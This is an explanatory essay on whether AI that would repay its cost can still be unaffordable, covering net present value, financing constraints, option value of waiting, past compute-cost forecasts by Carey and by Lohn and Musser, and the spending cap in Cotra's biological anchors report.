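# Whether AI that would repay its cost can still be too expensive to build, and what this means for AI timelines

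## How a project can be worth its cost and still not be affordable

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, will exist, usually with a probability for each year. Many timelines start from compute, the computation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers must pay for a training run, the process that produces a model, before the model earns anything. A forecaster who knows how much compute would be enough must therefore still work out who could pay for it, and in what year.

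Some people conclude from the sums involved that someone will soon build transformative AI because it would pay for itself many times over, while others conclude that it will come late because nobody can afford it.

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future" because of the return he expected. He held that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of intelligence. For ever larger projects to keep repaying their cost, each of these gains must be worth more than ten times the one before. Altman thought that the value of added intelligence rises faster than exponentially, which would eventually meet that condition.

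Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report included a mild form of the argument from cost, a cap on what any one project would spend. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, prefers to ask "how much until AGI?" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across many fields) rather than how long. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reported that he believes anyone with enough money for the compute could build AGI today, though he admits the cost would be enormous. If he is right, the date depends on when somebody can afford it.

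Even if a project would earn a high return, a particular company may not be able to raise the money for it. If the cost is falling quickly, a project that no one can afford today may be affordable in two years.

### Return, present value and feasibility

Suppose an AI system costs $1 trillion now and another $1 trillion one year later. From year 5, it yields $400 billion a year for 20 years.

Return on investment is a project's profit divided by its cost. Here the builder spends $2 trillion and receives $8 trillion, a return of 300%. That figure doesn't account for when the money is spent and received. A dollar received in year 20 is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could invest today's dollar elsewhere in the meantime.

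Net present value corrects for this. The analyst picks a yearly discount rate r, divides the net receipt (receipts minus costs) of each year n by (1 + r)^n, and adds up the results. The UK government's manual for judging public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), uses a rate of 3.5% after inflation for the first 30 years. At that rate, £1,000 of benefit in year 5 counts as £842 today. Private investors usually want a higher rate, and a still higher one for risky ventures. The standard rule of corporate finance is to accept every project whose net present value is positive (Schill, *The Profitability Index*, 2020).

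For the invented system, the answer depends heavily on the rate and on how much of the benefit reaches the builder:

| Discount rate | Share of the $400 billion that the builder receives | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | all | +$2.99 trillion |
| 8% | all | +$0.96 trillion |
| 12% | all | about zero |
| 15% | all | −$0.44 trillion |
| 8% | half | −$0.48 trillion |

At a discount rate of 8%, the receipts are worth $2.89 trillion today and the costs $1.93 trillion. The result is very sensitive to the rate because the costs fall almost entirely at the start and the first income comes much later. Raising the rate to 15% halves the value of the receipts but barely changes that of the costs.

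A project is economically feasible if some actual builder could finance it, supply it and survive it in the period in question. A project can have a positive net present value without meeting that test. Britain's Green Book requires officials to assess the two matters separately. A proposal needs an economic case, which covers value for money, a financial case, which covers whether the public bodies involved can afford it, and a commercial case, which covers how they will obtain the inputs. In the economic case officials discount future sums and count benefits to the whole of society, while in the financial case they discount nothing and count only the money that public bodies will pay and receive. An official appraising the invented system might report a social value of nearly $3 trillion in the economic case and report in the financial case that the department does not have $1 trillion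 this year.

### When the builder would lose money

The captured share is the part of a technology's benefit that its builder receives as income. Users keep some of the benefit through low prices, and competitors who copy the idea take another part. At a discount rate of 8%, the builder of the hypothetical system needs to capture about 67% of the $400 billion to break even. If it captures only half, it loses $480 billion, even though the system's value to the world is unchanged.

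Historically the share has been far smaller than that. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. A builder with that share would need to create about $12 trillion of benefit a year to break even on the invented system, or about a tenth of the world's current annual output. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, including ideas that rivals could copy cheaply. A company that held scarce chips, or a lead of a year or two over its competitors, could keep a much larger share while that advantage lasted.

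A weak point in the argument from expected return is the share of AI's value that its builders would capture. Altman expects "socioeconomic" value to rise steeply, but that value goes to everyone. In the same essay he compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. If AI follows that pattern, its builders could earn less than they spend even if the total benefit is vast.

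A high discount rate has the same effect on the builder's accounts. If investors demand a 15% return because they think the project is risky, it is unprofitable for them, and a better banking system would not change that. A government might still want to build the project, because it can count benefits that no company could charge for and discount them at a lower rate.

### When the builder would profit but cannot proceed

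The remaining obstacles apply to projects that would be profitable for their builder. One is a financing constraint, a limit on how much a builder can borrow or raise even for a project it expects to be profitable. Such limits may seem odd, because a borrower with a very profitable project could outbid everyone else for the money by offering a higher interest rate.

Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, explained why lenders may turn that offer down. A lender cannot fully observe how risky a borrower's plans are. If it raises its rate, cautious borrowers drop out, and a larger share of those who remain accept the high rate because they doubt they will repay. A higher rate also changes what each borrower does with the money.

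Their analysis includes a borrower choosing between two projects. In an example with invented numbers, a firm borrows $100 million and can choose a safe project that has a 90% chance of yielding $160 million or a risky one that has a 50% chance of yielding $192 million. If the chosen project fails, it yields nothing and the lender gets nothing back. The safe project yields $144 million on average, compared with $96 million for the risky one. But at an interest rate of 20%, the firm's expected profit is $36 million from either. Below 20% it prefers the safe project, and above 20% it prefers the risky one, because it pays the interest only if the project succeeds, and the risky project succeeds less often.

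The lender expects to recover $108 million at an interest rate of 20%. If it charges slightly more, the firm switches projects and the expected recovery drops to $60 million. Even at 92%, the highest rate the risky project could pay, the lender would expect only $96 million, so it stops at 20%. If more firms want loans at that rate than it has money for, it turns some of them away, which is called credit rationing. A rejected firm gains nothing by offering 25%. Demanding more collateral does not reliably solve the problem, according to Stiglitz and Weiss, because the borrowers able to provide it may be wealthy people who are inclined to take risks.

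Lenders may also shut out a whole class of borrowers whose projects are worth more in total than those that get funded, because a lender considers only its own share of the return. Stiglitz and Weiss concluded that nothing in such a market ensures that credit goes to the projects with the highest expected return. They showed that rationing can persist in a competitive market under plausible assumptions, one of which is that the borrower cannot add to the money it already has, but they did not claim that rationing is universal.

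A builder could try selling shares instead. Stiglitz (1995) noted in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection* that later economists had found that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs raise equity. Other models, with different assumptions about what investors do not know, produce rationing in the market for shares as well. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect limits on outside finance for AI, but does not show how tight they are. Such limits would affect a young company that depends on outside money much more than a large company that can pay for a good deal itself with profits from other products.

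Jean Tirole's textbook chapter *Some Determinants of Borrowing Capacity* (2006) describes the same limit from the investors' side. Investors can count only on pledgeable income, the part of a project's receipts that the builder can credibly promise to pay them. The rest has to stay with the people running the project, for instance to give them a reason to run it well. Suppose the builder of the invented system receives the full $400 billion a year but can pledge only 60% of it. At 8%, that is worth $1.73 trillion to investors, against costs of $1.93 trillion. The builder must supply the remaining $0.19 trillion itself. If it has the money, the project goes ahead and earns a profit of $0.96 trillion. Otherwise the project does not go ahead, even if everyone involved agrees that it would be profitable.

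A worthwhile project can also become unaffordable if its income arrives too late. Suppose lenders do advance the whole $2 trillion at 8%. If they want their interest in cash, the builder owes $160 billion in each of years 2, 3 and 4, when the system earns nothing. If they let the interest accumulate, the debt reaches $2.83 trillion by the time the first $400 billion arrives, and the builder pays it off in year 14. If the income instead starts in year 10, the net present value is still slightly positive, at about $0.04 trillion, but the debt reaches $4.16 trillion before any income arrives, and few lenders would wait that long without calling in their loans.

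Delays of this kind are common enough that the UK government tells its officials to routinely increase their estimates of how long projects will take and how much they will cost. Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the project, because another company may buy the half-finished data centres cheaply and complete them. The original investors then bear the loss, and the system arrives somewhat later.

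The second trillion carries a related risk. Stiglitz and Weiss describe a project that may succeed in its first stage but, if it doesn't, needs more money to avoid failing completely. The hypothetical builder is in a similar position after a year, when the first trillion has been spent and another trillion would bring in receipts worth $3.12 trillion at that date. Lending the second trillion would be very profitable, but someone must have that much available that year.

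Finally, power stations and advanced chip factories take years to build, however much a buyer offers. A rich buyer can outbid others for the existing supply, but that moves the shortage to someone else and adds little to the total in the short run. If the whole invented project starts three years late, its present value falls from $0.96 trillion to $0.76 trillion, which still makes it a good investment. If the builder has already paid and only the income arrives three years late, the value falls to $0.37 trillion, so the order in which the parts arrive matters a great deal.

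### When waiting pays better

A builder with the money and the inputs may still choose to wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that the usual net present value rule is wrong when a firm cannot get its money back and can postpone the decision. His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300.

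If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price rises and build only if it does. In that case, it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650 and gains $850. The expected gain from waiting is half of that, discounted by one year, or $386. This is $86 more than the firm would gain by building at once, even though building at once would be profitable. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the lost year of sales matters more than the chance to avoid building before a fall in price.

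Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed this reasoning into a general theory of investment. The theory suits AI hardware fairly well because computers, as Pindyck observed, lose much of their resale value as soon as someone buys them. A developer that regrets a purchase can therefore resell the hardware only at a large loss.

Falling costs strengthen the case for delay, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the cost of the hypothetical system halves every two years, and the system earns the same income for 20 years whenever it starts. At a discount rate of 8%, waiting one year raises the project's present value from $0.96 trillion to $1.41 trillion. The value peaks at about $1.77 trillion after a four-year wait, then declines because further delay loses more from postponing income than it saves in costs.

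That calculation assumes that nobody else builds the system first. Pindyck acknowledges that a firm may have to invest quickly to pre-empt a competitor, most obviously where the market has room for only one firm. AI developers who believe they are in such a race will spend earlier than the calculation would justify, and possibly too early for any of them to profit.

### How long the wait lasts

If the only obstacle is that the cost exceeds every builder's budget, the length of the wait follows from a short calculation. Let C be today's cost and B the largest budget that any one builder can commit today. Let g be the factor by which the cost falls each year and b the factor by which the budget grows. After t years the cost is C/g^t and the budget is B × b^t. The project becomes affordable when the two are equal, that is, when

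C/B = (g × b)^t.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / (ln g + ln b).

If a project costs $2 trillion and the budget is $200 billion, the project is ten times too expensive. If the budget doesn't grow, b is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If costs halve every two years, g is about 1.41 and the wait is 6.6 years. If costs fall sixfold a year, the wait is 1.3 years. The dispute over dates is therefore largely about g, which includes cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Measured rates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

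The starting gap affects the wait less than one might expect. If the system cost $4 trillion, the wait would be two years longer at the slow rate of decline and less than five months longer at the fast rate.

Budgets also change. If costs halve every two years, a budget that grows by 50% a year shortens the wait from 6.6 years to 3.1. A budget that shrinks by 20% a year, as it might after a financial crash, lengthens the wait to almost 19 years. If the budget shrinks at least as fast as the cost falls, the project never becomes affordable.

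Budgets can grow when earlier projects bring in cash. McGraw Hill's *Capital Rationing Models* gives the example of a firm that may invest only $10 million in each of two years and has four projects to choose from, all with positive net present values. If the firm ranks them by value per dollar, it picks two $5 million projects with a combined net present value of $28 million. It would do better to spend the first year's $10 million on a third project, which pays back $30 million a year later. That $30 million and the second year's $10 million would cover the fourth project, which costs $40 million, and the third and fourth projects together are worth $34 million. A developer that sells today's models to pay for the next training run is following the same plan, so its b depends on how well its current products sell.

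The formula gives the earliest date at which a builder could afford a system, but the builder may prefer to wait longer. If costs halve every two years, the lone builder of the hypothetical system would choose to wait nearly four years even with unlimited funds. With a budget of $200 billion, it would have to wait 6.6 years, so the shortage of money adds somewhat less than three years. If costs fall sixfold a year, the same builder would do best to wait about 1.6 years, which is several months after it could first afford the system.

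## 2018 to 2022: predictions that rising training costs would soon hit a ceiling

Forecasters were using the price of computing to predict when AI would arrive long before anyone ran a large training run. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do what the retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 could run at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he predicted humanlike machines in the 2020s, when he thought a computer of that power would cost about $1,000.

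The whole gap between those dates, at least 12 years, comes from price. Moravec thought a rare supercomputer would be more valuable for other work, such as physical simulations, than for doing what millions of people could already do. He did not think the $20 million would be impossible to raise. He also thought that tight budgets had held AI back before. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers moved to ever cheaper machines. The exceptions were fields such as oil exploration, where the returns were high, and chess, where computer companies wanted the publicity.

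The $1,000 threshold is based on each machine replacing one worker. But in the same article, Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to train software that developers would then copy into any number of robots. A developer can spread the cost of training over all the copies, so an expensive training run can pay for itself long before an artificial brain costs as little as $1,000. By 2018, AI companies were paying millions of dollars for a single experiment, and forecasters began to ask how much more they could spend.

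### Carey's calculation

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis usually called "AI and Compute", compared the largest AI experiments since 2012. The compute they used had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. It had doubled every 3.5 months, a figure OpenAI later revised to 3.4. Compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it could continue for several more years, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

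In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated when the largest AI experiments would become unaffordable. The compute they used was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing 10.8-fold a year. Carey assumed that the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 years (the long-run trend) or every 12 years (the recent trend), which is a factor of 1.8 or 1.2 a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the fall in price shows that the cost of the largest experiment was growing between 6.1-fold and 8.9-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gave 1.1 to 1.4 years because he made a small error in combining the two rates.

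He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. For the US government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project had reached.

| Limit on one experiment | Growth from $10 million | Time to reach it, according to Carey | Time with the slip corrected |
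|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (company) | 2,000-fold | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| $200 billion (US government) | 20,000-fold | 5 to 6 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

Companies could therefore keep up with the trend only until about the start of 2023, and the government until mid-2024. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey gave ten years as the longest the trend could last.

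He did not conclude that advanced AI was far off. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. With the median estimate of the brain's compute, this came to about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years, just before companies ran out of money. But the estimates he used ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the low end, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough compute, and at the high end, companies would run out of money before reaching the milestone.

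### Opposite readings of the same trend

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared Carey's reading with two others. The first was the writer's own initial view, which took the fast growth in compute as a sign that powerful AI was closer than people thought. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, drew the opposite lesson in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they believed, and the growth would also end sooner. He expected progress to slow fairly soon and to have reached a disappointing level when it did. He pointed out that people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more to discover new drugs at the same steady rate.

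The post's author replied with a simple equation in which capability equals compute times algorithm quality. If compute is higher than expected, either capability is higher or the algorithms are worse. Garfinkel assumed that people had judged capability correctly, so he had to conclude that the algorithms were worse. The author thought nobody could measure capability well enough to be sure of that. Using a lower estimate of the brain's compute, the author put the childhood milestone at about 10^25 FLOP and expected a project of that size within five years, even if the trend slowed. Developers would then have enough hardware but be waiting for better algorithms.

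This disagreement was about how much compute a given capability needs, so data on cost could not settle it. The data did persuade some people in the industry that a limit was close. Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, said in VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. In a later interview, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he said that the cost of top experiments was in seven figures and rising tenfold a year, but would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that".

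### Lohn and Musser's projection

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the most detailed version of the argument in *AI and Compute* (2022). They gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models had to be split across many chips, which caused congestion as the chips exchanged data.

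Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. It cost about $450 at Google's public rental price for its own AI chips, assuming the chips always ran at their advertised top speed. At that rate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million to train. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more accurate, but they chose low figures to avoid exaggerating the problem. They also held the price of compute constant, assumed that anyone with money could get chips, and left out the compute needed to prepare data.

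They then extended OpenAI's trend. By the end of 2021, the largest model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost more than $450 million. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson. In June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States. Cheaper compute would delay that only to November 2026 if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

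The other two limits, chip supply and traffic jams, looked just as close. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would occupy all of those chips for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year. As for the traffic jams, one copy of Megatron-Turing, a large 2021 model, already took up 280 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could divide such models much further.

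No one would spend a year's GDP on one model, so the trend had to break within two or three years. Lohn and Musser suspected it had already broken, because GPT-3 fell below the trend line. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on compute.

### What happened to compute and to cost

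The trend did break, as predicted. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest training run had doubled less than once in the previous three years, after about ten doublings in the three years before that. The trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Keeping up with it would have required spending between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion on one experiment. That is far below Carey's limit of $20 billion, so the largest companies fell behind the trend long before they ran out of money. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds and that growth could stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

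The trend may also have been less steep than it looked. *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* (2022) put the doubling time of the largest models after 2017 at about nine months. A reader pointed out that AlphaGo Master, a Go system from January 2017, had used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. A co-author of the post was sympathetic to treating it and AlphaGo Zero as exceptions. On that view, one company's unusual spending on Go had made the growth up to 2018 look faster.

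GPT-3 appeared during this lull. It used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it could write passable computer code, which its developers had not specifically intended. This is some evidence against Garfinkel's expectation of disappointing progress, but it is imperfect because the compute used for language models was still catching up with that used for the Go systems, and so was growing faster than the record.

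Spending, meanwhile, kept rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The estimates included the energy used and the value the chips lost during the training run. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This is much slower than the sixfold to ninefold growth in Carey's calculation, but it still adds up to a factor of 80 in five years.

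By the same method, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train. Buying the chips and other hardware for it cost about $800 million. Somebody has to raise the larger sum in advance, while the smaller one is the training run's share of the cost if the owner later uses the chips for other work. At 2.4-fold growth a year, costs take more than three years to rise 20-fold, so a forecast of when training becomes unaffordable can shift by years depending on which cost it uses.

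Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies were paying the nine-figure sums that Pesenti had thought impossible, though only about a fifty-thousandth of what the old trend implied for mid-2026. Engineers had also found ways around the traffic jams and were training models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

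Estimates of recent growth differ. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the compute of frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have grown more slowly than compute mostly because chips have become cheaper. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks only the most expensive training run to date and finds that this record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about doubled each year.

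Because of the slower growth, training runs reached Carey's childhood milestone seven years after his article instead of three and a half. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is close to the milestone's median value. On Carey's figures, that much compute would have cost about $31 billion at 2018 prices, more than he thought any company could pay. At his two rates of price decline, the cost would have fallen to $8 billion or $0.6 billion by 2025. The $500 million that Bengio and colleagues give for a frontier run is close to the lower figure, although the comparison is rough because Carey's starting cost included preliminary experiments.

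Budgets also grew. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That covers all the company's uses of compute, not one training run, but at that rate its spending would reach Carey's $20 billion in about half a year. If the cost of a single run starts at $500 million and grows 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $20 billion in about 2030.

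### From a ceiling to a date for AI

When training costs grow several times faster than the budgets that pay for them, the growth has to slow down, and an error in the assumed budget hardly changes the date of the slowdown. In Carey's calculation, a budget ten times larger extended the growth by little more than a year. This reasoning about the slowdown was sound, but no date for any particular capability follows from it, because that depends on how fast compute grows afterward and how much compute the capability needs.

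Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. Developers would reach that scale in 2.9 years on the 2018 trend, or in 4.3 years at the fivefold annual growth measured since 2020. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, at the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports for performance per dollar, it would take about 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait in all three cases. The cost projections ruled out the 2018 trend but gave no basis for choosing between the two slower scenarios.

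The factor of 1,000 is a guess as well. Frontier developers had roughly reached Carey's median milestone by the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that leading systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. They warned that weak revenue could lead companies to cut spending and so limit progress, but also that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

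## The biological anchors report of 2020 and its limit on spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It is the best-known attempt to estimate both how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model and when a single project could first afford that compute. Cotra called a model transformative if its copies, once in wide use, would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

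In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra described the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. Transformative AI could arrive sooner if developers got the same effect from several specialised models, or later if they had the compute but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### From the brain to a training run

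Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had reached it by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and he treated each firing as one to ten operations. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing power, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

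That is only the computing power needed to run the model, and training takes far more. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. The computation needed for training depends on the size of the model and on what Cotra called the horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Nobody knew the right length, so she used three ranges. She added three estimates based on other quantities: the computation a brain does by the age of 32, the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI summarised the results and the weight she put on each.

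| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 65% for the three horizons together |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. A tenfold mistake about budgets is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should remain very uncertain after reading the report.

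### How much a project could buy

The other half of the model describes how fast the affordable amount of compute grows. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling about a millionfold. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test, but had no transformative model to work on. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms at between a hundredfold for the lowest anchors and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor.

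For spending, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Her reasoning, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), quotes at length, was that enthusiasm for deep learning would carry companies to runs of a few hundred million dollars with little revenue to show for it. After that she worked backwards from what a company could raise by 2040 if it had a transformative model in sight:

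- Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each.
- The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought that one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of that for a single risky venture, which is $100 billion to $500 billion.
- A whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, because of salaries, data and smaller experiments.

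She concluded that a project in 2040 could spend about $100 billion on the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling roughly every two years. (An exact two-year doubling would give $181 billion.)

Cotra's long-run cap on spending for one training run was 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. If spending kept doubling every two years, it would reach the cap in about 2042, at some $400 billion in 2020 dollars, but in her model spending grows more slowly as it nears the cap.

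Multiplying these assumptions gives the affordable compute for each year. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2040, $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30, because a dollar buys 64 times as much compute. If better algorithms have halved the compute required every three years since 2025, this is equivalent to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, close to the median of the short-horizon anchor. Repeating this calculation for every year and every anchor, Cotra found a probability of about 8% that training would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

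### The comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects

Cotra based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, an average of 0.34% a year, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year. Alexander wrote that the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of GDP a year at its height, equal to about $100 billion in the economy of 2022.

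The 1% cap is lower than those totals, but it covers only the compute for the final run. By Cotra's ratio, the whole project would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end lies between the two historical cases, and the high end is nearly three times the cost of Apollo. Both historical cases were government programmes that taxpayers funded without expecting any income from them. They are evidence of what a determined country can afford, but not good evidence of how much a company could raise from investors who want their money back.

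### What a rational firm would invest

When Cotra published the draft, a reader questioned tying the spending limit to one country's GDP, since multinational companies might do the spending. Cotra had considered using world output instead, but in that case wanted a lower percentage, because people coordinate less well across the world than within a nation. She suggested a more detailed method, which would calculate how much a rational firm should be willing to invest from estimates of the surplus a transformative model would create for the world, the share its developer would capture, and the size of the leading firm over time.

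Cotra's definition makes the surplus fairly easy to estimate. If growth rises from 2.8% to 32% a year, a $120 trillion world economy produces an extra $35 trillion in the first year and an extra $82 trillion in the second. A builder that captured 2.2% of this, the average share that Nordhaus found for American innovators, would receive about $0.8 trillion in the first year and $1.8 trillion in the second. At a discount rate of 8%, those receipts are worth $2.3 trillion, or about nine times her spending cap for 2025. A firm that saw a one in ten chance of success could therefore justify spending nearly the whole cap, even if rivals caught up after two years.

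This sum overstates the builder's gain, because much of the extra output would have to pay for the chips, power stations and machinery that produce it. If the builder captured a 0.2% share, the same one in ten chance would justify spending only about $20 billion. The size of the leading firm does not affect how much a project is worth. It matters only if the firm cannot raise as much as the project would justify, so Cotra's "rational" budget already included a financing constraint.

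The reader doubted that the spending would be rational. Much of the wealth that Microsoft created has gone to global development, which does not add to the company's profits, because one of its owners chose to give the money away. If the money for transformative AI came from a budget for altruism or exploration, companies could spend more than they would on projects that have to pay back on schedule. Cotra agreed that this could happen but thought that companies would more likely spend less than the rational amount. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and capital constraints might stop companies from spending as much as those profits would justify.

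Her figures on cash suggest that each of them could be right about projects of a different size. She noted that a few leaders at a large technology company could decide to spend its tens of billions in cash. They could do so out of conviction, regardless of the company's accounts. A project of several hundred billion dollars needs lenders or new shareholders, who have less reason to share that conviction. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that lenders may refuse even a very profitable borrower.

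### Would a higher cap bring the date forward?

The reader who preferred to measure spending against the world economy estimated that this would allow two or three further doublings, worth four to six years. Another reader argued that a government could go much further. Nvidia was charging about $33,000 for an H100, its leading AI chip, and this reader thought it could break even at $1,500. A government that committed 1% of GDP and pressed Nvidia to sell near cost would get 22 times as much compute for its money, or "9 years overnight". The reader added that 1% of American GDP, about $230 billion, was less than Google's yearly revenue, so even a private company might reach the cap if it could persuade its investors.

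Both readers assumed that each doubling of affordable compute saves two years, which overstates the gain because chips and algorithms also improve during those years. Once spending has reached the cap, the affordable compute in Cotra's model still grows by about 70% a year, so two or three extra doublings save 2.6 to 3.9 years. The 22-fold price cut would save four to six years, depending on when it came. That price cut is also optimistic, since an H100 needs expensive memory and packaging besides silicon.

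Raising the cap on spending has no effect until spending reaches the cap, so forecasts for earlier dates depend more on how fast spending grows than on the cap. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projects that the cost of the largest training run will pass $233 billion in 2032 if the historical trend continues, or in 2040 if growth slows as the author expected, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

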